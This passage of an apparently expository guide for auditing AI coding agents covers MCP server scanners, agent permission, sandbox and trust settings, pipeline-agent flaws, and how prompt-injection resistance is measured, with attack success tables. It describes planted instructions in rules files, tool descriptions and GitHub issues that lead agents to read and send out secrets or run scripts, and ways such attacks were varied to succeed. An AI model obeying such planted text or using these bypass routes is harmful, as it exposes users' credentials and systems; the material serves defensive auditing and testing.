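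Kumar and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many of their findings an attacker could use. *Agent Smith in Action*, published in November 2026, offers some indication. Zha and colleagues built a scanner called SCAN-MCP, which combines static analysis with language models, and ran it on 10,121 servers offering 90,200 tools. It produced 27,123 reports. They then took a sample of 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported effect in an isolated virtual machine. They did the same for the reports of four other scanners on the same servers:

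| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Semgrep, which searches code with fixed rules, is probably the closest of these to the main tools Kumar and colleagues used. Its result suggests that many of their 15,962 findings might not be confirmed in the same kind of test, although the two studies used different tools and looked for somewhat different problems. Some unconfirmed reports may be correct, because the testers counted a report as unconfirmed when they lacked a login or storage service that the server needed.

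SCAN-MCP also missed many flaws. Tencent's scanner found 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP did not report, and the language model alone found 44. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, it found 44 more real flaws, but the share of reports that they could confirm fell to 32%. An auditor who needs a short list of likely problems should therefore keep the filters on. One who wants to miss as little as possible should switch them off and allow much more time for checking reports by hand.

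Both studies also argue that weaknesses become more dangerous in combination. Kumar and colleagues point out that 87% of the servers with weaknesses in their tools' code also had weaknesses in areas such as access control. But they count missing authorisation among the latter, and it appeared in 81% of the 191 servers, so a large overlap would be expected even by chance.

Zha and colleagues have better evidence because they tested combinations of tools directly. In one server, a tool for running commands blocked certain dangerous ones, but an attacker could get around this by first using another tool on the same server. The researchers confirmed 19 of 20 reports of this kind, across nine of the 100 servers. In all 19 cases, the attack failed when they tried the last tool in the sequence alone, so an auditor who tested each tool separately would have missed these flaws.

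The study covers only combinations within a single server, but a developer may connect several at once. The researchers collected their servers between April and July 2025, so many have probably changed since. Their sample produced no reports of combinations from servers with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of these reports in the full collection. The 27,123 reports are best treated as leads, since the researchers tried to reproduce only 150.

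### Checks on every change

An audit examines an MCP server at one moment, while its developers may change it every day. Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Codebase-Memory*, describe a project that runs its security checks on every commit (a saved set of code changes) before the change enters the main version. Codebase-Memory is an MCP server that maps the structure of a repository, so that an agent can look up which functions call each other without reading every file. Its eight checks are:

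- An approved list of dangerous function calls, such as those that start other programs. A new call fails the check unless the developers have reviewed and justified it.
- A search of the compiled program for unexpected web addresses, embedded credentials and suspicious encoded data.
- A record of network connections during a test session on Linux. The program may contact only the local machine, the system that looks up internet addresses, and GitHub's release service.
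- A trial installation, which confirms that the installer writes only to the expected folders and stays out of those that hold credentials.
- A test of the main functions, which also confirms that no process keeps running after shutdown.
- A scan of the project's web interface for outside domains, tracking scripts and hidden frames.
- A set of 23 hostile inputs, including malformed messages and attempted database and shell injections, none of which may make the server crash or hang.
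- Checksums for the 72 files of outside code that the project includes, to detect tampering.

Most of these eight checks would also work for other MCP servers, and an auditor could run several of them without the developers' help. The test with hostile inputs needs a stricter pass criterion, because an injection can succeed without causing a crash. The auditor should also confirm that the server refused the input and that no file or database changed. None of the checks tests for planted instructions, although one of the server's tools passes source code from the repository to the agent.

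Before each release, the project also signs the program, attaches a record of how it was built, and submits it to more than 70 antivirus engines. At least 60 engines must respond, and a single detection blocks the release. Users can verify the signature and the build record.

In a case like Amazon Q's, the build record would have been accurate but of little use, because the malicious code came from the official repository. The checks on each commit would have been more likely to catch it, provided the stolen token could not be used to bypass them or change their rules. Vogel and colleagues are describing their own project, so an auditor should ask for the logs of past checks and confirm that nobody can merge a change that fails them.

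### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task requires it. One might explain how to prepare a company's releases. Skills are harder to audit than ordinary plugins because the harmful part may be a sentence in plain English. For instance, a skill's upload script may be legitimate, but its instructions may tell the agent to run it on the wrong file.

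The auditor should read the instructions and the scripts together, and note anything the skill downloads when it runs, since the author can change that material after the review. The company can pin the approved version and restrict who may install new ones. Running the skill in an isolated environment with canary secrets may reveal some harmful behaviour, but not behaviour that depends on a condition the test doesn't meet. Researchers have evaded scanners for malicious skills, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe. The auditor should also limit the files, credentials and network connections that any skill can reach.

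## Which settings, permissions and instruction files need checking?

The same version of an assistant can be fairly safe on one laptop and dangerous on another, because its settings determine what it may do without asking. These settings come from the user's home folder, the repository, the company's device management system and sometimes the vendor's server. An auditor has to find out which settings are in force on real machines and who can change them.

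### Defaults differ between products

*An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) compares Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they stood in May 2026. The paper, from the security company NCC Group, covers agents that run on the user's own computer, in both graphical and command-line versions. Plaskett drew on the vendors' documentation, Codex's public source code, sandbox rules taken from a Mac, and vulnerabilities that the vendors had already fixed. The paper leaves out MCP servers and plugins, and concentrates on attacks that run commands rather than those that steal data. It describes the products' design but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

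| Product | Sandbox for commands | Asks before trusting a new folder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, command line | Off by default; available on macOS and Linux, but on Windows only through its Linux subsystem | Yes |
| Cursor, editor | On by default on macOS | Not by default |
| Cursor, command line | Three sandboxed modes and one without a sandbox on macOS | Yes |
| Codex, command line | On by default, with separate versions for macOS, Linux and Windows | Sources differ |

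The source for the Codex default is Vaughan (2026), who blogs about the tool. Plaskett reports a trust dialog only in the command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor, but Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes one in Codex too. An auditor can check whether Codex has one by opening a new folder in the installed version.

An inventory entry such as "Cursor, sandbox on" is incomplete without the operating system and client type. Defaults also change. In May 2026, Claude Code's standard mode ran only reads without asking for permission, but Anthropic now lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions. A machine may therefore behave differently from when an auditor examined it in the spring, even if nobody has reconfigured it.

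### The checklist

The names of the settings vary, but most coding agents have some version of these nine:

| Setting | Safe state | Check on a real machine | How it drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission mode | Risky actions need approval, and nobody can switch off all checks | Try to start the assistant with checks off; read the saved approvals | Users save "don't ask again" approvals; updates change the default |
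| Sandbox | On, and commands don't run if it fails to start | Ask for a harmless file outside the project folder | Someone turns it off to get a job working |
| Network access | Off, or limited to a short list of addresses | Request an unlisted test address with each tool that can reach the network | The list grows |
| Workspace trust | On, and nothing in the repository runs before the user accepts | Open a harmless test project whose settings would create a marker file | The project's settings change after the user has accepted |
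| Hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) | Only reviewed hooks can run | Collect the hooks from every settings file and compare them with the approved list | A commit or plugin adds one |
| Rules files | Every change needs a named reviewer's approval | Compare the files on the machine with the approved versions | Developers and agents edit them during ordinary work |
| Approved tools | Only listed MCP servers can start | Add a harmless unlisted server and see whether it starts | The program behind an approved name changes |
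| Excluded files | The assistant can't read files that hold secrets | Put a canary secret in one and try to read it with each tool | New secrets go into files that no rule covers |
| Central settings | Company policy overrides users and projects | Set a conflicting value locally and see which one applies | Updates change where the assistant looks for the policy |

Most of the checks involve trying an action on a machine, because a settings file shows only how someone intended the assistant to behave. The auditor should run them on randomly chosen machines, including some with each operating system, and not on a demonstration laptop from the IT department.

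### Permissions, sandbox and network

In Claude Code, a permission rule can deny an action, require the user's approval or allow it. The harness checks deny rules first, then approval rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. It combines rules from the user's, the project's and the company's files, so an auditor who reads only one file can miss an approval saved in another. In auto mode, the classifier acts only after the harness has checked these rules. Anthropic therefore recommends a central deny rule for anything that must never happen, even if the user or the classifier would accept it.

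The rules work only if the harness interprets each command correctly. Claude Code lets certain read-only commands run without approval, and Plaskett lists flaws, since fixed, that allowed such commands to change files or run programs. Anthropic regularly removes dangerous commands from the set that can run without approval. An auditor can't test every command but can confirm that each machine has a version with the latest fixes.

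Claude Code and Codex also have modes that skip approval. Anthropic intends its version only for isolated containers and virtual machines. According to Praetorian, a security company, many experienced users run Claude Code this way anyway, because constant prompts defeat the purpose of automation. Praetorian warns that a Docker container, a common way to isolate software, is not a security boundary without further hardening. If a company permits the mode inside containers, the auditor should test what the agent can reach from inside them.

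A sample policy from Cato Networks, a network security company, shows a strict sandbox configuration. It turns the sandbox on, treats a missing sandbox as an error, forbids running commands outside the sandbox and lists the domains that commands may contact. Without the error setting, which is easy to overlook, a policy that works on a company's Macs might have no effect on a Windows laptop that can't run the sandbox.

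Even a working sandbox doesn't cover everything a code assistant runs. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but hooks typically run outside it. In May 2026, dynamic workflows, a feature in which the model writes a script that calls tools, also ran outside the sandbox. The protection for this feature was an approval dialog, which users could accept without opening the script.

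Sandboxes also tend to limit writing more than reading. Vaughan reports that Codex's default lets commands read files anywhere but write only in the working folder. The macOS rules that Plaskett printed for Claude Code also begin by allowing commands to read any file. Under such settings, a planted instruction could still get an agent to read a password stored outside the working folder. The network settings determine whether the password can then be sent off the machine.

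Codex blocks network access by default, according to Vaughan (2026) in *The AIRQ Report*. If the user turns network access on, Codex can send traffic through a proxy that permits only listed domains. Claude Code usually asks before it contacts an outside address. Cursor's editor contacts a list of trusted hosts without asking, and Plaskett points out that some of them, such as GitHub, carry material that anyone can publish. An attacker could use such a host to deliver instructions and collect data.

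The auditor should check whether an outsider can publish to any listed domain or observe requests to it. Anthropic fixed a flaw of this kind in its list of pre-approved sites. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes how an attacker could have used one of those sites as a covert channel for data, and lists 2.1.163 as the first fixed version.

### Trust dialogs and hooks

Trust dialogs have failed in several ways. On Windows, Claude Code versions earlier than 2.1.90 could run a program from a repository before the user accepted the dialog. Plaskett lists four more fixed flaws with the same general effect, three in Claude Code and one in Cursor's command-line version. The auditor should repeat the test in the checklist after an update, since a new feature may read a project's files before the user accepts the dialog.

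Even when the dialog appears on time, it can become less informative from one version to the next. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Claude Code's dialog used to warn about MCP servers in a repository and offer a way to decline them, but Anthropic removed the warning in version 2.1. Adversa AI examined four command-line agents, and according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the dialog's preselected answer was "yes" in most cases. With "yes" preselected, a developer who presses Enter out of habit starts whatever programs the project names. An auditor can keep a screenshot of the dialog for each version and ask a few developers what they think they are agreeing to.

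Auditors should search for hooks separately because hooks can run shell commands without any decision by the model. The search should also cover other settings that start programs, such as Claude Code's apiKeyHelper, which names a script that fetches a credential. Plaskett found that the agents loaded new hooks only at start-up, which would give a company some time to notice a malicious one. But according to Anthropic's settings reference from June 2026, Claude Code reloads hooks and permissions during a session, so an auditor shouldn't count on that delay. Each reload also triggers an event, and the company can attach its own hook to that event to log the change.

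### Rules files, tools and excluded files

A rules file influences the model but does not enforce anything. If AGENTS.md contains an instruction never to open the folder with the production passwords, the harness will still open it if the model makes a tool call to do so, unless a permission rule or the sandbox blocks it. Auditors sometimes receive such an instruction as evidence of a control, and should ask for the matching deny rule.

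Searching the repository won't find every rules file, because Claude Code also reads a personal CLAUDE.md from the user's home folder and a local one that developers normally keep out of the shared repository. An agent may also protect its settings files but not its instructions. The protected paths Plaskett shows for Cursor include its settings and tool lists but exclude the folders that hold rules and skills. The auditor should also check recent changes to instruction files for text unrelated to the project, including invisible characters.

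The list of approved tools is easy to misread. In Claude Code's central settings, an empty list of allowed MCP servers blocks all of them, while a missing list allows any. Another setting approves every server listed in a project's own file, and it should normally be off. If a list identifies servers only by name, the auditor also has to check which program each name starts. A list in one product doesn't apply to the developer's other assistants.

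Excluded files need a deny rule in each product, and the rule has to match the real file names. A rule for ".env" does not cover a copy named "env-backup.txt". The auditor should try to read the canary secret with both the assistant's file-reading tool and a shell command, because different parts of the harness may handle the two requests.

### Central settings

Central settings are the only part of the configuration that a careless developer or a malicious repository should be unable to change. Claude Code ranks settings in this order of priority: central settings, command-line options, the developer's local settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. A short sample policy from Anthropic blocks reads of two locations that hold secrets, turns off the mode that skips approval, and ignores permission rules from any other source. Without the last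 restriction, a project could still add its own allow rules. According to the guide by PromptArmor, a security vendor, the equivalent file for Codex is requirements.toml.

Companies can deliver the policy from Anthropic's server or through their device management system. *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*, a copy of Anthropic's documentation, recommends device management for companies that have such a system, because the operating system can stop users from editing the policy file. An auditor can test this protection by trying to edit the file from an ordinary developer's account.

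A policy can stop working even if nobody changes it. From version 2.1.75, Claude Code on Windows no longer reads the policy from one of its earlier locations. A company that missed the announcement would still find a correct file on every machine, but the file would have no effect. Policies from a server can take effect late. Claude Code keeps a local copy and checks for changes at intervals, and Anthropic warns that a session left open for weeks may not follow a new policy. A minimum version rule keeps an outdated version of Claude Code from starting but doesn't end a session already running. A company can require Claude Code to fetch the current policy before starting a new session and to exit if it can't.

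### Who is responsible for unsafe settings?

Plaskett at first found it hard to tell which dangerous behaviour the vendors intended, and proposes a way to separate it from vulnerabilities, based on how vendors have responded to past reports. Under this proposal, the product has a vulnerability if an attacker's code runs before the user has trusted the folder. Once the user has trusted it, programs that the project's settings start are the user's responsibility. The vendor still has to make the sandbox and network controls work, request the approvals it has promised, and protect its settings files and everything outside the project folder. A mode that skips approval is an accepted risk if it behaves as documented.

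This line is clear enough in most cases, but a large set of flaws published in December 2025 shows where it is disputed. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months testing AI-equipped editors and extensions, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. Marzouk found more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received CVE identifiers, and named the collection IDEsaster, after IDE, short for "integrated development environment".

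The attacks all relied on long-standing editor settings that start a program or fetch something from a web address. These settings were reasonable when only the developer could edit them, but an agent that follows a planted instruction can edit them too. The editor then does the harm through a feature that works as designed. Because many products share these features, some of the attacks worked in every AI editor Marzouk tested. Some vendors patched their products, while others documented the risk and left users to manage it.

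In February 2026, Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that once a user trusts a folder, their command-line agents continue to treat it as trusted even when the project's settings later change. A contributor could change the program behind an approved MCP server, and the agent would start the new program the next time a colleague updated their copy of the project and opened it. All three vendors closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a vulnerability.

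Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting its future contents, and that teams should catch bad changes through ordinary code review. OpenAI was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and about several tools prompting for the same change. The vendors could add that developers already run a trusted project's tests and build scripts, often without reading them. Anyone able to slip in a malicious agent setting could probably put the same command in a build script, so another prompt would block only one of several ways to run it.

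Mindgard replies that the dialog doesn't mention future changes, and that the people who can later change a project may not be the ones the user originally trusted. A reviewer may also miss a one-word change to a settings file when forty files have changed. These settings rarely change, so a prompt for each change would be a small burden. In 2025, Cursor released a fix for nearly the same problem thirteen days after learning of it, and VS Code asks for confirmation again when an MCP server's configuration changes. Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's settings and would only need to compare it with the approved one.

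Mindgard has the better argument about the prompt itself, since two competitors already ask again without apparent difficulty. The vendors are right that asking again wouldn't make a malicious repository safe. It also matters when the code runs. A build script runs only when somebody starts a build, but an MCP server can start as soon as the developer opens the agent, perhaps just to ask what has changed.

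As with the built-in browsers, an auditor can apply the company's own criterion whatever the vendors decide. For example, the company might require a second person to approve any change to a setting that can start a program before the change takes effect. The auditor would then check whether the repository enforces this for every file with such a setting, and whether the central settings block unapproved hooks and servers.

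### Agents that run unattended

In a build pipeline, nobody is present to answer a prompt, so the product or the company has to decide in advance what to trust. Vendors have sometimes chosen very permissive defaults. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes one in Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code on GitHub issues and proposed changes. The action used to enable every MCP server named in a proposed change, even if a stranger had submitted the change. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-47751*, the stranger could then run code on the build machine and take the secrets available there.

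The auditor should first establish who can trigger the agent, directly or indirectly. The Hacker News (2026) reports a separate flaw, found by RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security, that let an attacker take over vulnerable public repositories by opening a single issue. Anthropic's own repository for the action used the same workflow, so an attack there could have spread to every project that relied on the action. Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days and strengthened the action over the following months. An employee may also trigger the agent. In an advisory from the security company Tenable on what appears to be the MCP server flaw, a privileged user starts the agent with a comment, and the agent then loads settings that an outsider wrote. For each workflow, the auditor needs lists of who can start it and who can write the content it reads.

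Next, the auditor lists the secrets the job can reach. These often include the key for the model provider and a GitHub token. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* also mentions OIDC tokens, which a job uses to prove its identity to other services. An attacker who obtains one may gain access far beyond the repository.

The auditor next checks the agent's write permissions. An agent that sorts bug reports needs to add labels, but it doesn't need to change code or the files that define the pipeline. Even permission to comment can be dangerous. In an attack described in The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Claude's output contained leaked credentials, and the workflow posted it as a public comment. Claude Code has a mode that permits only pre-approved tools, which suits pipelines better than a mode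 that skips approval. The auditor can test all of this in a copy of the repository by replacing the real secrets with canary secrets and submitting a harmless planted instruction from an outside account.

Public records may not show that an installed version is unsafe, as with Cursor's browser fix. The same outlet reports that the three vendors paid researchers for finding flaws in pipeline agents but did not publicise the flaws. Records can also conflict. The CVE entry lists 1.0.74 as the fixed version of Claude Code Action, while Tenable lists 1.0.78. A company can avoid having to decide which is right by requiring version 1.0.94 or later, which also contains the fixes for RyotaK's flaw.

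At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meged had tested each agent in the vendor's own repository with its default configuration. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the vendors therefore couldn't blame a customer's mistake. A single GitHub issue from an outsider could start an attack, and the results included stolen credentials. All three products had the same weakness: one part of the harness marked something as safe, and a later part relied on that label to allow a more powerful action than the first part had checked for.

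*Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) summarises the companies' responses. Anthropic released several patches. According to Witts, Meged found three flaws, each after Anthropic had fixed the one before. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when nobody is present. In OpenAI's workflow, an early stage could alter the AGENTS.md file that a more privileged stage then followed, so OpenAI separated the stages. It now documents that file as untrusted input.

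Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws, but Underhill warns that companies with similar workflows may still be exposed. For instance, OpenAI's change to its own repository doesn't fix a workflow that a customer built with the same structure. Meged advises anyone who deploys an agent to "read the defaults, not the documentation".

Google's fix to Gemini CLI shows why an auditor has to read the whole workflow as well as the version number. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), earlier versions automatically trusted the project folder when they ran unattended. In the mode that skips approval, they also ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run. Version 0.39.1 corrected both problems, but workflows that specify an older version don't receive the update. Updated workflows can't load the project's settings until the company sets a variable declaring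 the folder trusted. Google tells companies whose agents read text from strangers to harden the workflow before setting that variable. Because a company can set it to "true" without hardening the workflow, an auditor who finds it set still needs evidence that the work was done.

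## How is resistance to hidden instructions measured?

In a prompt-injection test, testers plant harmless instructions where the agent will read them, give it ordinary work, and count how often it follows them. Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage after an agent has followed a planted instruction.

### How a test works

Suppose a company wants to know whether a bug report could get its agent to leak a password. A test could have five steps:

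1. The tester chooses a harmless goal that stands in for a harmful one, such as getting the agent to send a canary secret to a server that the tester controls.
2. The tester sets up a machine like a developer's laptop, with the canary secret in place of a real credential.
3. The tester lists the places where an outsider could put text that the agent reads, such as bug reports, rules files, code comments, web pages and the descriptions of MCP tools. The instruction goes into one of these places at a time.
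4. The tester gives the agent a normal task that should lead it to the planted text. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the machine. The tester repeats the run many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.
5. A program reads the log of tool calls and network traffic, and decides whether the agent carried out the planted instruction.

The model's reply to the user is poor evidence of whether an attack succeeded. The model may run a command before calling the instruction suspicious, or announce an action that the harness then blocks. The tester should also decide in advance how to count partial successes, such as when the agent reads the canary secret but doesn't send it.

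Some runs should contain no planted text. These control runs show how often the agent takes the same action anyway, which matters if the goal resembles ordinary work, such as listing files. Testers should also check the log to make sure the agent read the planted text, because a run in which it never opened the bug report doesn't test resistance.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attack's goal. If 12 of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. Some publications also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so a reader needs to know which figure a report is quoting. If the 400 attempts covered 20 scenarios and the 12 successes fell in eight of them, the second figure would be 40%.

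The attack success rate depends on the harness and its settings as well as the model. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 4 Sonnet in two products, using the same attacks on the same project. The attacks succeeded in 69% of tests in Cursor and 52% in GitHub Copilot.

The attack success rate also depends on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Each rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness, settings and tasks, and an auditor should record all four.

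### 314 instructions in a rules file

In a study published in September 2025, Liu and colleagues tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102, both now long out of date. They wrote 314 instructions covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and planted them in rules files one at a time. In each test, they gave the assistant a routine request to reorganise the code and three minutes to respond. They let both products run any command without approval, and ran each test once.

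| Product and model | Attack success rate on one TypeScript project |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

With Cursor's automatic choice of model, the rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects in different languages. The same team's May 2026 article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, repeats the overall range of 41% to 84% from these tests, so it is not a second measurement.

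The program that judged success could count an attack as successful even if the agent ran only part of the expected command. When two researchers checked 339 results by hand, they found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99% accuracy, but that the agent had carried out the whole action in only about 90% of the successes.

The rates also varied by type of attack. Attempts to explore the machine succeeded 91% of the time, but agents often list and search files during normal work, so control runs would be especially useful for this type. Attempts to send data out succeeded least often, at 56%. The review by Maloyan and Namiot wrongly lists data theft as the most successful type, at 84%, so it is safer to take such figures from the original paper.

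An attack could fail without the assistant recognising it. In 45% of the tests of Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent ran only ordinary commands. Liu and colleagues interpret these failed attacks as a sign of some built-in resistance, but they didn't collect the conversations or the models' reasoning, so they couldn't tell whether a model had rejected the planted text or overlooked it.

The most useful result for someone designing a test comes from a smaller experiment with 20 of the attacks. When the researchers varied the user's request, between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded. When they kept the request the same and varied how the planted text presented the same instruction, between 0 and 19 succeeded. A tester who had tried only the least effective wording would have reported an attack success rate of zero for a product that was easy to attack.

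The researchers granted automatic approval partly so that they could run thousands of tests. A company that requires approval might see fewer successful attacks, but the researchers found that restricting terminal commands was not enough to stop the attacks.

### Seven clients and four attacks

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, planted instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools. In November 2025, they connected seven MCP clients, meaning programs that link a model to MCP servers, to a malicious server of their own. They then made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. The planted instructions had four goals:

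- Files: read files that hold credentials and pass the contents to the tool.
- Logging: record every later tool call along with the user's request.
- Link: show the user a link that hides its real address.
- Script: download a script from the internet and run it.

The researchers rated a result "safe" if the client prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it finished without detection.

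| Client and version | Files | Logging | Link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue 1.2.10 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow 1.7 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

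Huang and colleagues conclude that Claude Desktop and Cline were the most secure and Cursor the most vulnerable. Cline's high ranking is debatable because it ran a stranger's script, which is probably the most damaging of the four outcomes, while Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI had no unsafe results. However, Huang and colleagues report that Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", so the two tools' results on this test may show obedience to the user more than to hidden text.

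A "safe" rating can have several causes. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because the researchers considered such links impossible to create in a terminal. In other tests, the model refused. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet each had a partial result on a different attack, which again suggests that the harness affects the result. The paper gives one verdict for each client and attack instead of a success rate, so an attack that works one time in twenty could easily have been rated "safe".

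The researchers also looked for six security features:

| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent or weak | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks tool descriptions before accepting them | None | Cline, Gemini CLI | The other five | None |
| Shows the user what a tool call contains | Cline | Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue, Gemini CLI | Cursor, Langflow | None |
| Detects planted instructions | Cline (by pattern), Claude Desktop (by the model's refusal) | Gemini CLI | Claude Code, Cursor, Continue, Langflow | None |
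| Warns the user about risky actions | Claude Desktop, Cline | Claude Code, Continue, Gemini CLI, Langflow | Cursor | None |
| Runs tools in a sandbox | None | None | Cline, Continue, Langflow | Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI |
| Keeps a log for later review | Cline | Claude Desktop, Continue | Cursor, Langflow | Claude Code, Gemini CLI |

The sandbox assessments are based on documentation, not tests. An auditor can resolve most of the unclear entries by examining an installed copy of the assistant, for example looking for Claude Code's session files.

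### What a clean result means

Suppose an auditor makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no more than about 1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

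A 1% success rate per attempt is still a serious risk if an attacker can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can also spread the attempts across many companies by planting text in the documentation of a popular package, where many agents could read it.

Small differences between products may also mean little. One assistant might fail three times in 300 attempts while another never fails. Even if the two were equally resistant, all three failures would fall on the same product about a quarter of the time.

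These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but test attempts often aren't. An auditor might reach 300 attempts by using ten planted texts 30 times each. If the model responds to each text about the same way each time, the test is closer to a sample of ten. With no successes among ten texts, the upper bound on the share of similar texts that would work is 26%. Trying many different texts and places a few times each is usually better than repeating a few of them hundreds of times.

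The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, so further attempts on them added little. A tester who wants to know the risk from 100 attempts should therefore make 100 attempts in each scenario rather than extrapolate from a single attempt.

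### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks. This makes models easy to compare, but a vendor can train a model to resist known attacks without making it resistant to new ones. A real attacker who fails can change the text and try again. Results from a fixed set therefore tend to overstate a model's resistance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results from both kinds of test. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a company that uses the newer model should check that model's card.

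The fixed set comes from Gray Swan, a security company that worked with UK and US government institutes. It contains 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public competitions, across 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. In the coding scenarios alone, they succeeded 0.3% of the time with 15 attempts. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, they succeeded 9.2% of the time with 15 attempts across all scenarios.

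Even this benchmark gives different results as its contents change. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 with 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The new attacks may not explain the whole increase, because Anthropic also changed how it ran the test.

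For the second kind of test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade to improve its attacks on 40 coding scenarios. Shade then made 200 attempts in each scenario against newer models. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. Probes, an extra safeguard, inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

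| Model, with extended thinking | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 was more resistant than either Fable model to the earlier attacker, but without probes it was the least resistant of the four models to the stronger one. The earlier results were therefore a poor guide to how well it resists better attacks. The probes helped every model, but even with them on, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

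Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive. Shade trained on the same scenarios it later attacked, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's exact setup, and repeated attempts may attract attention. But the test may also be too easy for the models in one way, because Shade trained against earlier Claude models and did not adapt to the new ones. A real attacker can buy access to a popular assistant and practice against the current version unnoticed. The table also leaves out Claude Code's auto mode, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

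### Which model answered?

The Fable figures also include responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic may pass it requests that a classifier flags as related to cyberattacks. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses to requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, none succeeded in 2,826 such requests.

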